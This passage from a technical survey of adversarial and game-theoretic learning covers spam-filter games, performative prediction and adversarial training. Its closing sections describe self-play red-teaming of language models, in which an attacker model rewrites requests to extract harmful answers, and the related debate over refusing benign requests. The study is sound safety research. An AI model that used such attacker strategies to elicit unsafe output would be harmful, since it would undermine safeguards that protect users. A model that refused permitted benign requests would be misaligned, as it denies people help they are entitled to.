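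The researchers sorted each collection by date and drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part to train each filter. They repeated this 20 times with different draws. They divided the later mail into 20 consecutive blocks and tested the filters on each block, so the test mail was always newer than the training mail.

They scored the filters by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, and recall is the share of spam that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1. For each block, they used a paired t-test at the 5% level to decide whether one filter was significantly better than another. Four collections with 20 blocks each give 80 comparisons for every pair of filters.

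The table lists wins and losses for the first filter in each pair. The remaining comparisons showed no significant difference. In the 2012 column, the Stackelberg results come from the thesis and the others from the journal article.

| Pair of filters | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression against ordinary logistic regression | 72–0 | 59–5 |
| Nash logistic regression against ordinary SVM | 72–0 | 57–8 |
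| Nash logistic regression against minimax SVM | 40–6 | 57–5 |
| Logistic Stackelberg against ordinary SVM | 69–6 | 63–5 |
| Logistic Stackelberg against minimax SVM | 30–18 | 56–1 |
| Logistic Stackelberg against worst-case Stackelberg | 48–9 | 48–9 |
| Logistic Stackelberg against Nash logistic regression | 16–14 | – |
| Minimax SVM against ordinary SVM | 64–2 | 20–30 |
| Ordinary logistic regression against ordinary SVM | 44–6 | 2–40 |

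If two filters were equally good, chance alone would produce about four significant differences in 80 tests, so chance can't explain the large margins. But the tests aren't independent, because the same 20 trained versions of each filter appear in every block of a collection. The counts also don't show how large the differences were.

The Nash and logistic Stackelberg filters beat the ordinary and minimax filters in both years. The Nash support vector machine (SVM) beat the minimax SVM 57 to 3 and the ordinary SVM 65 to 2. It did about as well as Nash logistic regression, with a slight lead of 30 to 22.

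The baselines' results were much less stable. In 2011, ordinary logistic regression beat the ordinary SVM 44 to 6, but in 2012 it lost 40 to 2 on the same four collections. The Stackelberg models' results against one another are identical in both years, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers trained or tuned the baselines. The exact margins against those baselines therefore deserve little weight.

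The minimax SVM is a special case because the researchers used a different adversary for it each year. The adversary could rescale features in 2011 but only delete words in 2012. The 2011 version beat the ordinary SVM 64 to 2, while the 2012 version lost to it 30 to 20. The 57–5 result is evidence that Nash training works better than preparing for up to 25 deletions per spam message, but it is weaker evidence about minimax training in general.

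That comparison doesn't test the objection that minimax training prepares for senders who disguise invoices as spam, because the deleting adversary never alters legitimate mail. The Stackelberg model with worst-case loss comes closer to testing it, because its adversary gains from errors on both kinds of mail. In the thesis, that model beat the deletion-only SVM by only 36 to 24. In 2011 it lost 57 to 2 against Nash logistic regression and 48 to 9 against the logistic Stackelberg model. The two Stackelberg models use the same loss for the learner but different goals for the senders. Their comparison is the best evidence in these studies that getting the generator's goals right matters, although the generator's losses on spam also have different shapes in the two models.

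The tests show little sign of an advantage from committing to a filter first. The logistic Stackelberg model beat Nash logistic regression 16 to 14, with no significant difference in the other 50 comparisons. Nash logistic regression had the better record against most of the other filters in 2011. But these tests could hardly have shown a leader's advantage, which arises when senders see the filter and adapt to it. The later messages in the collections already existed, and their senders had never encountered any of these filters.

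### Against a simulated opponent

Brückner and colleagues also tested what happens when the data generator really does play its equilibrium action. They gave the learner one sample of 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages and the generator another. The generator computed its equilibrium changes and applied them to its own sample. The researchers then measured how well an ordinary filter and a Nash filter classified both the original and the changed messages, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The F-measures for logistic regression were:

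| Collection | Unchanged mail: ordinary filter | Unchanged mail: Nash filter | Changed mail: ordinary filter | Changed mail: Nash filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Researchers' own mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

Nash training raised the F-measure on mail that senders had changed in all four collections, but lowered it on unchanged mail. On the provider's mail, it lowered the F-measure by 0.033 if senders changed nothing and raised it by 0.013 if they played the equilibrium. If these are the only two possibilities, the Nash filter has the higher expected score only when the probability of equilibrium play is above about 72%. The break-even probability is about 65% for the researchers' own mail and roughly 14% for the other two collections.

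On the provider's mail, the Nash support vector machine scored 0.939 on both unchanged and changed messages, while the ordinary SVM scored 0.955 on unchanged messages and 0.928 on changed ones. On TREC 2007, the Nash version scored higher even on unchanged mail, by 0.981 to 0.979.

In this experiment, the Nash filters face an opponent that follows the theory exactly, including the value of $\rho_{+1}$. Brückner and colleagues call the set-up "semi-artificial". The tests on later mail are more realistic in this respect, and Nash logistic regression did well in them, which suggests that Nash training helps prepare a filter for the ways the mail had changed. But mail also changes as products, customers and topics change, and the experiments can't separate those changes from deliberate evasion.

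### How much the senders change

The pattern already described for the commercial provider's mail, with heavy changes to spam and hardly any to legitimate messages, appears in all four collections. The table gives the average number of words that senders add and delete per message at the equilibrium of Nash logistic regression, as Brückner and colleagues counted them. The last column shows the deletions that the minimax SVM expects:

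| Collection | Legitimate mail: added / deleted | Spam: added / deleted | Spam, minimax: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial provider | 0.7 / 1.0 | 22.5 / 31.2 | 24.8 |
| Mailing lists | 0.3 / 0.4 | 8.6 / 10.9 | 23.9 |
| Researchers' own mail | 0.4 / 0.2 | 24.3 / 11.2 | 24.2 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 15.0 / 11.4 | 24.7 |

The Nash model allows changes to legitimate mail as well as spam, with the same transformation cost and cost factors for both. Under the minimax SVM's assumptions, the adversary can alter only spam.

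The minimax adversary can make up to 25 deletions without penalty, and it uses nearly all of them in every collection. In the Nash model each change is penalised, so the amount of rewriting varies. The generator's regularisation parameter was 8 throughout, and Brückner attributes the variation between collections to the learner's parameter, which he tuned separately for each one.

In the researchers' own email, the equilibrium spammer adds about twice as many words as it deletes. The minimax SVM is designed to withstand only deletions. This may partly explain its poor results in 2012, but nobody tested a version that allowed additions.

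In the Stackelberg model, the changes to spam nearly disappear when the penalty for rewriting is high enough. Brückner and Scheffer found 9.9 word additions and 11.6 deletions per spam message at $\rho_{+1}=16$, but only 2.4 and 2.8 at $\rho_{+1}=256$. At $\rho_{+1}=1{,}024$, the generator added less than one word per message and deleted less than one, so a game-theoretic filter has little to account for.

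### What limits the spam results

On TREC 2007, the game-theoretic filters lost their clear advantage. All methods performed about equally well, with some of the game models slightly ahead. Brückner and colleagues suggest that the mail hardly changed during the short collection period. If they are right, the result supports their explanation of the gains elsewhere, and a provider who retrains often enough may gain little from modelling the senders.

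A filter trained on 400 messages needs strong assumptions to generalise at all when the collection contains hundreds of thousands of different words. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and even the largest set held only 3,200 messages, far fewer labelled messages than a large email provider has. The newest messages in the collections are from 2010, and all the filters are linear.

The F-measure counts a blocked legitimate message and a missed spam message as equally serious, but for an email provider the first error is usually much worse. Both spam studies also gave every message the same cost factor, because the researchers had no information about individual costs. The experiments therefore leave out cases where the players care about different messages, which is one way their costs can fail to mirror each other.

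In their 2016 spam test, Rota Bulò and colleagues found the minimax SVM more robust than the Nash SVM. This test also used TREC 2007, with 1,000 training messages, but its attacker knew the filter, unlike the senders in the 2011 and 2012 tests.

Tuning is unlikely to explain the Nash SVM's failure. Rota Bulò and colleagues used separate validation data to choose every filter's parameters, including those describing the assumed opponent, for the best average detection across all strengths of this attack. They let the minimax adversary alter between 8 and 63 words, depending on which limit worked best. In 2012, by contrast, the researchers had chosen the limit of 25 deletions by testing on slightly newer mail that no simulated attacker had altered.

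The attacker in the 2016 test uses its whole budget of changes and incurs no penalty for them. It resembles the spammer in the strictness game who always makes full effort. Of the four spammers in that game, this was the only one against whom the minimax filter gave the lowest loss.

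## Who moves first, and what each side knows

Research on the Nash and Stackelberg models has emphasised different answers to the factual question of whether real spammers know the filter they face. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer stressed that spammers can probe a filter. A year later, Brückner and colleagues called full knowledge of the filter a pessimistic assumption. Both can be right, since spammers can learn something about an undocumented filter from each of its decisions.

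### How long a filter stays secret

*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) calculates how quickly someone can infer a classifier from such decisions. In the simplest example, a fraud filter accepts a transaction if its risk score is below a secret threshold between 0 and 1. Someone who can submit transactions with any score can halve the range of possible thresholds with each answer, and after ten answers knows the threshold to within 0.001.

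Filters with many weights take longer to reconstruct, and the time also depends on how they handle doubtful cases. Suppose a filter may send a fixed share of transactions to manual review. Reviewing those closest to the boundary is the better defence against a fraudster who already knows where the boundary is, but a fraudster who doesn't know can infer from each review that the boundary is near. Reconstruction then takes on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ queries, where $d$ measures the flexibility of the family of classifiers and $\epsilon$ is the error that the fraudster will tolerate. If the reviews are chosen at random, it can take about $d/\epsilon$. For $d=1{,}000$ and an error of 1%, that is roughly 4,600 queries against 100,000, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

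Some models fall between full knowledge and none. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people know the institution's past classifiers but not the current one, so they respond to a weighted average of the past ones.

The strictness game shows what partial secrecy does to the solution. Suppose the spammer sees the filter with probability $q$ before choosing its effort, and otherwise has to rely on a guess. If $a$ is the effort of a spammer who guesses, the provider's expected cost is

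$$q(1-s)^2+(1-q)\,a(1-s)+\tfrac12s^2.$$

At an equilibrium the guess is correct, so $a=1-s$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero, with $a$ held fixed, and then inserting this value gives

$$s=\frac{1+q}{2+q}.$$

The provider chooses the Nash filter, ½, when the filter is secret and the Stackelberg filter, ⅔, when it is public. If the filter leaks with probability $q=\tfrac12$, the provider chooses 0.6 and its cost is 0.34, compared with 0.375 when the filter is secret and 0.333 when it is public. An even chance of a leak therefore gives the provider more than four fifths of the leader's advantage. The leak helps the provider here because a strict filter discourages only the spammers who know about it.

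### When the data generator leads

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010) reverse the order in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*. Their adversary changes its data first, and the learner then observes the change and adjusts the classifier. Liu and Chawla also let the data generator lead. Brückner and Scheffer object that a spammer would have to disclose its templates in advance, but in the setting of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, the adversary discloses its changes by using them.

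One example from Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues is a detector that raises an alarm when a computer sends too many emails in a day. A spammer whose virus sends the emails can avoid detection by sending fewer, but earns nothing by sending none. The detector's owner responds by lowering the threshold, but can't lower it too far without flagging ordinary users. At the equilibrium, neither side wants to move again. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues use the classifier's performance at that point to decide which features are worth collecting, since a feature that works well at first may be little use once the adversary has adapted.

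If the spammer leads in the strictness game, it knows that the provider will answer an effort of $a$ with $s=a$. Its cost is then $-a(1-a)+\tfrac12a^2$, which is smallest at $a=\tfrac13$. The three orders of play compare as follows:

| Who moves first | Strictness | Effort | Provider's cost | Spammer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0.333 | −0.056 |
| Neither | ½ | ½ | 0.375 | −0.125 |
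| Spammer | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0.278 | −0.167 |

Both players do best when the spammer moves first. The spammer then limits its effort because more would provoke a stricter filter, so the provider can filter everyone's mail less strictly.

This agreement depends on the costs. If each unit of effort also adds a processing cost of $k$ to the provider's loss, the provider prefers to lead once $k$ exceeds about 0.58. In the newsletter game with equal regularisation parameters, each player prefers to follow, because the follower's cost is 0.4147 and the leader's is 0.4245.

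### Retraining until nothing changes

Many providers neither commit to a filter for good nor compute an equilibrium. They retrain whenever the mail has changed. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse where this leads. They replace the generator's cost function with a map $P$, where $P(w)$ is the distribution of data that follows when the learner deploys the model $w$. With $\ell(z;w)$ for the learner's loss on a data point $z$, including any penalty, they define two kinds of model:

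$$w_{\text{stable}}\in\arg\min_w\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P(w_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(z;w)\big],\qquad w_{\text{opt}}\in\arg\min_w\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P(w)}\big[\ell(z;w)\big].$$

A stable model is the best one for the data it induces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it induces, even if another model would fit the optimal model's data better. When $P(w)$ is the generator's best response, a stable model and its data form a Nash equilibrium, and an optimal model is the Stackelberg leader's choice. In the strictness game, the stable filter is ½ and the optimal one is ⅔.

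The definitions don't require an opponent with goals. In an example from the same paper, a coin's chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. For one choice of parameters, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 77% in the favourable case, which matches the true probability. The optimal model predicts 90% when the true probability is 80%, but its squared error is lower, at 0.170 against 0.179, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable.

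Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model under these conditions:

- The learner's loss is strongly convex in the model, with curvature of at least $\gamma$.
- The gradient of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the model or in a data point.
- The data distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ for each unit of change in the model. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
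- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is below $\gamma/\beta$.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If any of the conditions on the loss or the sensitivity fails, retraining may never converge.

For senders with the linear loss and equal cost factors, every message moves by $w/\rho_{+1}$, so $\varepsilon=1/\rho_{+1}$. The learner's penalty guarantees a curvature of at least $\rho_{-1}$. Retraining therefore converges if $\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}>\beta$. The condition in the uniqueness theorem is also a lower bound on this product.

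However, a unique equilibrium doesn't guarantee that retraining converges. The strictness game has only one equilibrium and satisfies Rosen's condition, but $\varepsilon$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are all 1, so it just misses the convergence condition. Suppose the provider starts with $s=0$. The spammer responds with full effort, and the provider retrains to $s=1$. The spammer then gives up, the provider sees no evasion and returns to $s=0$, and the cycle repeats. Measured after each of the spammer's responses, the provider's cost alternates between 1 and ½, averaging ¾, which is twice its cost at the Nash equilibrium.

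The provider might not notice how badly it is doing if it evaluates each new filter on the data used for retraining. On those data, full strictness has a loss of ½ and zero strictness has a loss of 0, so the average loss appears to be ¼.

Smaller steps stop the cycle. If the provider moves only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to the filter that retraining recommends, then

$$s_{t+1}-\tfrac12=(1-2\eta)\big(s_t-\tfrac12\big).$$

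Half-steps reach the equilibrium in one round. Steps of three quarters overshoot but halve the distance to it each time, and any fraction strictly between 0 and 1 converges to it. Gradient steps therefore converge in this game even though it doesn't meet Perdomo and colleagues' conditions for them, which are sufficient but not necessary. Full retraining also converges if the spammer is less responsive. With twice the penalty on the spammer's effort, the filters move through 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375 toward the new equilibrium at ⅓.

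Retraining in smaller steps leads to the Nash filter, not the leader's. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between stable and optimal models by $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ is the largest rate at which the loss changes with the data, so the two models are close when the data hardly respond to the model. In the strictness game the bound is 2, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1. The actual gap is ⅙.

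Finding the optimal model is harder than finding a stable one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the learner can check stability with data from the deployed model alone. To confirm that a model is optimal, the learner would have to know what data every other model would have induced.

### The slower player leads

A provider that reacts faster than the spammer has a much lower average cost in the strictness game's cycle. The filters still alternate between 0 and 1, but the provider uses each one mostly on the data it was chosen for, which brings the average cost close to ¼. The spammer spends half its time making an effort that the new filter cancels almost immediately, so it has good reason to look ahead.

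Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, turn this into a general argument that the slower player leads and the faster one follows. In their example, spammers rewrite their messages once a week. If the provider keeps a filter in place for months, the spammers do best to adapt to it. If the provider retrains every few hours, the current filter hardly matters to the spammers, because their clicks over the week depend on how the provider retrains the filter in response to their new messages.

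Zrnic and colleagues prove a version of this for each order of play. When the learner is slower, it can try a slightly altered model in each period, record the loss after the generator has adapted, and use the result to choose the next model, all without knowing the generator's costs. Its average loss approaches that of the Stackelberg leader if the leader's loss is convex in the model and the generator learns to respond well within each period. When the learner is faster and fully retrains between the generator's moves, the average losses approach those of the game led by the generator. This result assumes that the generator learns to take the retraining into account, so it doesn't apply to the short-sighted spammer in the cycle.

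They also find standard learning problems where both sides prefer the generator to lead. In one, the learner fits a linear regression, and people shift their features by up to a distance $B$ to raise their predicted outcomes. When the true coefficients have length 1 and $B=2$, if the learner leads, its loss is 0.40 above the unavoidable noise, and people raise their average prediction by 0.40. If the people lead, the learner's extra loss falls to 0.25 and the people's gain rises to 0.50. They shift only half the distance allowed, because a larger shift would make the learner rely less on the features. For $B\le1$, the order makes no difference.

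A provider can thus influence the order of play through its retraining schedule. One with high processing costs might keep a strict filter in place long enough for spammers to see that effort doesn't benefit them, while another might gain from retraining quickly. But the model has a single population that adapts at one pace, and real senders surely differ. The method for a slow learner may also need many trials. Zrnic and colleagues ran their simulations for 50,000 periods, which would take about 960 years at one period a week.

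Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the pace of adaptation varies between applications. Traffic settles within hours of a change in route recommendations, but loan applicants may need years to learn how a new model works. The lender also has to wait to see who defaults before it can retrain on correct labels.

### What recent mail reveals about the senders

A learner that computes its filter in advance needs an estimate of the generator's costs. Brückner and colleagues reasoned that recent mail should contain some evidence of these costs, because spammers had already changed their messages since the oldest mail in each collection. But from the hold-out mail on which they tuned the filter, they could estimate only the learner's parameter $\rho_{-1}$, not the generator's $\rho_{+1}$. They suggest this was because even the most recent training mail was too different from the test mail.

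A more basic difficulty is that the senders of the hold-out mail had never encountered any of the filters in the experiment. Their messages could only contain responses to the filters in use at the time, which the collections don't record. Such a test shows which value of $\rho_{+1}$ happens to produce a useful filter, but not how much senders will change their messages when the filter changes.

An observer would learn much more from a known filter and a linked pair of messages. Suppose the earlier sender, with a logistic loss and $\rho_{+1}=1$, has a message that originally scores 2 and lowers the score to 1.23 under a filter with $\lVert w\rVert^2=1$. An observer who knows the form of the loss can work out $\rho_{+1}$ from this change. But a sender with a linear loss and $\rho_{+1}=1.29$ would make the same change, so the observer needs a second filter to tell them apart. If $\lVert w\rVert^2=4$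 and the original score is again 2, the first sender lowers it to 0 and the second to −1.09.

### Inferring costs from responses

Newer methods try to recover players' costs from their observed responses. Bemporad and Tatarenko fit cost functions whose predicted best responses match the observed ones as closely as possible. Each observation pairs one player's best response with the other players' actions. Applied to spam, their method would need the senders' responses to a range of known filters.

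The fitted costs may differ from the sender's real costs. Adding a term that depends only on the filter changes the sender's cost but never its best response, so response data cannot reveal that term. A learner can still use the fitted costs to choose a filter, since it only needs to predict the response, but someone using them to measure how much a filter harms honest senders could get the wrong answer.

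Bemporad and Tatarenko assume that the observed responses are optimal. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) relaxes this assumption for people who alter their features to get a better decision. It lists a limited set of changes that each person might consider, including no change, and assumes that people are more likely, but not certain, to choose options with higher utility. The method then fits four behavioural parameters to pairs of original and altered features. According to the paper, the method recovers these parameters reliably from real human data, and the classifier's performance remains stable when the estimates contain some noise.

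A lender might have both the original and altered versions of an applicant's data if the applicant applies more than once. An email provider usually sees only the altered message and has to guess what the spammer would have written without a filter.

Sometimes the learner can measure the costs more directly. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest counting the money a fraudulent borrower spends on improving a profile, or the traffic a botnet gives up to avoid detection. The learner can also change the costs. A lender that asks for proof of home ownership raises the cost of a false claim, and can rerun the model with the higher cost to predict the effect.

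For a learner that only wants to predict responses, a useful dataset would contain:

- the exact model in use at each time, with some changes made at random, so that they don't merely follow changes in the data;
- features from the same people or spam campaigns before and after each change of model;
- true labels, and enough time between changes for people to adapt;
- a comparison group whose model stayed the same, to separate responses from ordinary drift.

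Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has built a real-world dataset by deploying different models and recording the data each one induced. Such a dataset would cover only the deployed models, and collecting it could be expensive or unethical. A bank, for instance, would have to make some lending decisions with models it expects to be worse. Most experiments therefore use invented data, or real data with responses computed from an assumed formula.

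In simple cases, a few trials could be enough for the leader to learn how the other side responds. A provider in the strictness game that tries $s=0.4$ and then $s=0.6$ sees efforts of 0.6 and 0.4. If it assumes that effort falls linearly with $s$, it can predict the response to every filter and find the leader's choice of ⅔ without knowing the spammer's costs. Its own costs in the two trials are 0.44 and 0.34, not far from the Nash cost of 0.375.

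The prediction for ⅔ lies outside the range the provider tried, though, and the response there might be different. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) considers the further complication that the costs of changing features may depend on the classifier. If a stricter filter led spammers to buy better rewriting software, for example, their costs under the old filter would be a poor guide to their response to the new one.

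## Separate objectives in neural-network and language-model training

Developers who train a neural network to withstand attacks usually build the attacker themselves, so they have to choose its objective instead of estimating it, as an email provider does with spammers. The simplest choice is the exact opposite of the network's objective, which makes the game zero-sum.

There are two reasons to give the attacker an objective that isn't the exact opposite of the network's. First, although their aims may be directly opposed, a computer can't optimise the attacker's aim directly, and the usual substitute misleads the attacker. Second, real attackers may want something other than the network's failure.

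### An attacker that maximises the wrong loss

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives the technical argument in the case of image classifiers. The attacker may add a small change $\eta$, of size at most $\epsilon$, to an image $x$ with true class $y$. The attacker wants the network to misclassify the image, and the network's developers want to prevent this. But the classification error is either 0 or 1, like the simplest losses in the spam game, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined and gradient methods cannot optimise it. Standard adversarial training therefore replaces the error with the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The network is trained to minimise this loss, while the attacker chooses $\eta$ to maximise it.

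The replacement works for the network because the loss, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering the loss limits the error. The attacker raises the loss, which need not raise the error.

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy loss can fail to cause an error even when it could have caused one. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and the attacker can choose between two changes. After the first, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.0011, one other class 0.0009 and the rest 0.001 each, so its answer is still correct and the loss is about 6.8. After the second, the true class has a probability of 0.49 and a wrong class has 0.51, so the answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. The attacker picks the first change because its loss is higher.

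Robey and colleagues also work through a classifier with two features and three classes, whose scores are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The first class is correct. At the point $(0,-1)$ the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the attacker may move the point by 0.8. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy moves it to $(0,-0.2)$, where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0. The loss is 0.97, but the classification is still correct. A move of the same length to $(0.57,-0.43)$ gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57. The third class now has the highest score, so the classification is wrong, although the loss is slightly lower, at 0.92.

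Cross-entropy compares the true class with all the other classes combined, but an error occurs when just one other class scores higher. With two classes, there is only one other class, so both objectives lead to the same change. The problem therefore doesn't arise for a spam filter with logistic loss.

### A margin for the attacker and an upper bound for the network

The remedy is to let the attacker maximise a margin. If $f_j(x)$ is the network's score for class $j$, the margin of a wrong class is

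$$M_j(x)=f_j(x)-f_y(x).$$

The network makes an error when some margin is positive. The attacker looks for the change that makes the largest margin as large as possible, while the network keeps its usual loss $\ell$:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(f_w(x+\eta^*),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \eta^*\in\arg\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \max_{j\neq y}\ M_j(x+\eta).$$

If the largest margin is positive, $\eta^*$ causes an error. If it is negative, no allowed change can make a rival class score higher than the true class, so no error is possible. Maximising the margin therefore solves the attacker's original problem exactly, and the margin has useful gradients. The resulting problem is bilevel, with the network as the leader. The two sides still have opposite aims, but one objective is no longer the negative of the other.

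Robey and colleagues say that the standard method "voids all guarantees" on robustness. That is too strong if the attacker finds the true maximum. When the loss is scaled to be at least 1 for every error,

$$\max_\eta\,\text{error}(x+\eta)=\text{error}(x+\eta^*)\le\ell(x+\eta^*)\le\max_\eta\,\ell(x+\eta).$$

The standard method minimises the expression on the right, so it keeps a minimax guarantee, but a looser one. In the example with 1,000 classes, the true worst-case error is 1, while the margin attacker gives a bound of 1.03 and the cross-entropy attacker gives 9.8. Worse, the standard method then trains the network on a change that the network already handles correctly.

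The bilevel form also makes training harder. The attacker's best response $\eta^*$ changes with the network's weights. In a zero-sum game, the gradient can be computed without accounting for this, because a small adjustment to $\eta$ can't raise a loss that is already at its maximum. Here $\eta^*$ maximises the margin instead of the loss, so the adjustment matters. The published algorithm first finds the perturbation, then takes a gradient step on the loss at the perturbed image. If that step treats the perturbation as fixed, as adversarial training usually does, the network is being retrained against the latest attack, as in Perdomo and colleagues' model, and is not optimising as a leader.

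### Results on images

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on the ten-class CIFAR-10 images. They were particularly interested in robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks during training and then falls. The table compares the best version of each network, chosen on held-out images, with its final version. The columns for attacked images show accuracy, in per cent, against a 40-step gradient attack and APGD, a version that adjusts its step size.

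| Training | Unaltered images, best | 40-step attack, best | 40-step attack, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10 attack steps | 83.7 | 45.9 | 39.5 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| Margin, 10 attack steps | 85.4 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| Margin, 20 attack steps | 82.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

With ten attack steps, the best versions were about equally robust, but the margin method's robustness hardly declined with further training. It is unclear how much this advantage matters, since the standard network lost 6.5 points against one attack but only 1.7 against the other. The last standard network did better against APGD, even though APGD is supposed to be the stronger attack. A developer can also avoid most of the decline by stopping training early.

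Training takes more computation because the attacker has to run a separate search for each wrong class. That means nine searches per image on CIFAR-10, and would mean 999 with 1,000 classes.

The margin attack was more clearly useful for testing finished networks. On nine leading networks from a public ranking, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster. AutoAttack is a standard collection of four attacks. An existing attack that also targets one wrong class at a time did equally well or slightly better on all nine networks, so the new attack's main advantage is its simplicity. The nine networks, most of them much larger than a ResNet-18, kept between 63% and 71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Compared with them, the margin-trained networks were not especially robust even in 2023.

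Later work has pursued the bilevel idea more than the margin. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) found that bilevel methods generally did better than standard adversarial training and its common variant TRADES. In the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), Robey leaves open whether training with the margin attack converges and how much data it needs.

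The attackers discussed so far will accept any error. Those who attacked Ehrenberg and colleagues' image classifiers wanted particular errors, and a similar difference in aims arises with language models.

### A zero-sum game with a safety theorem

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a method called Self-RedTeam, which they first released in 2025, to train a language model to refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones. The same model acts as an attacker, which rewrites a harmful or benign request, and as a defender, which answers the rewritten request. A separate classifier then decides whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender is rewarded for harmless answers and for refusing only harmful requests. The attacker's reward for the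 same outcome is the negative of the defender's.

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- An unsafe answer scores −1, and a safe one scores at least 0.
- A refusal is always safe, so a defender that refuses everything never scores below 0.
- The defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt.
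- The attacker can send any prompt.

Suppose some prompt gets an unsafe answer at an equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to −1. Since the attacker is already doing as well as it can, the defender's score must be −1. But the defender could raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so this is not an equilibrium.

The theorem is weaker if answers are random, as they usually are with language models. The same argument then shows only that the average score for each prompt is at least 0. A defender that answers a prompt unsafely 40% of the time and scores 1 otherwise has an average of 0.2. This can happen at an equilibrium if the attacker has another prompt that keeps the defender's score at 0. The attacker then never sends the first prompt, so the defender has no incentive to improve its answer to it.

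*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter solution concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to answer every prompt optimally, including prompts that the attacker never sends. If a safe answer is always available, an optimal defender never gives an unsafe one, even at random. The proof does not use the attacker's reward, so the stronger guarantee would also hold in a non-zero-sum game, although *MAGIC* keeps its safety reward zero-sum.

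Both theorems describe an equilibrium and don't show that training reaches one. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge.

Self-RedTeam's actual rewards are not purely zero-sum either. Both roles earn reward for using the required format, and the attacker also earns reward for preserving the intent of the original request. Liu and colleagues treat these extra terms as approximate limits on what the players may do, and say the theorem then applies unchanged. But one of their example limits forbids the defender from refusing benign requests, which rules out the proof's fallback, a defender that refuses everything. The proof would need a different fallback that is safe on every prompt and still answers all the benign ones.

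### The gibberish objection

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that the attacker's reward should not simply be the negative of the defender's. Their method, AdvGame, which first appeared in December 2025, trains two separate models because they think a model able to write harmful attacks can't also be a safe defender.

In AdvGame, the defender should answer benign requests helpfully and deflect harmful ones. A good deflection engages with the question and offers safe information on a related subject. Gibberish is neither helpful nor a good deflection, so if the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. According to Paulus and colleagues, that task is too easy, and the defender would learn little about resisting real attacks.

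They therefore swap the two criteria. On a harmful request the attacker gains when the defender complies, and on a benign request it gains when the defender deflects. A rewritten request that changes the original meaning always loses to one that preserves it. For a harmful request, the rewards compare roughly as follows:

| Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward, negated | Attacker's reward, swapped |
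|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | low | high | high |
| Gibberish | low | high | low |
| Plain refusal | middling | middling | low |
| Safe, relevant information | high | low | low |

For harmful requests, the judge's instructions put unreadable answers and full compliance in the same lowest band, 0 to 2 out of 10. With a negated reward, the attacker would score about the same for eliciting either one.

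The objection is convincing for this scoring system, but it doesn't apply to every zero-sum reward. Self-RedTeam's classifier would presumably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. If each part of the reward is worth 1, an attacker with a harmful request gets 2 for a harmful answer and 0 for gibberish. With a benign request, it gets −2 for gibberish, the worst possible result. So Self-RedTeam's reward gives the attacker no special incentive to provoke gibberish.

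Self-RedTeam has the opposite weakness, since the defender receives the maximum reward for a nonsensical answer to a benign request. Liu and colleagues found that their reward does not account for conversational quality. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter model with private reasoning on the game reward alone, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 36.9 to 21.0. Adding ordinary answers to the training raised the score to 38.1.

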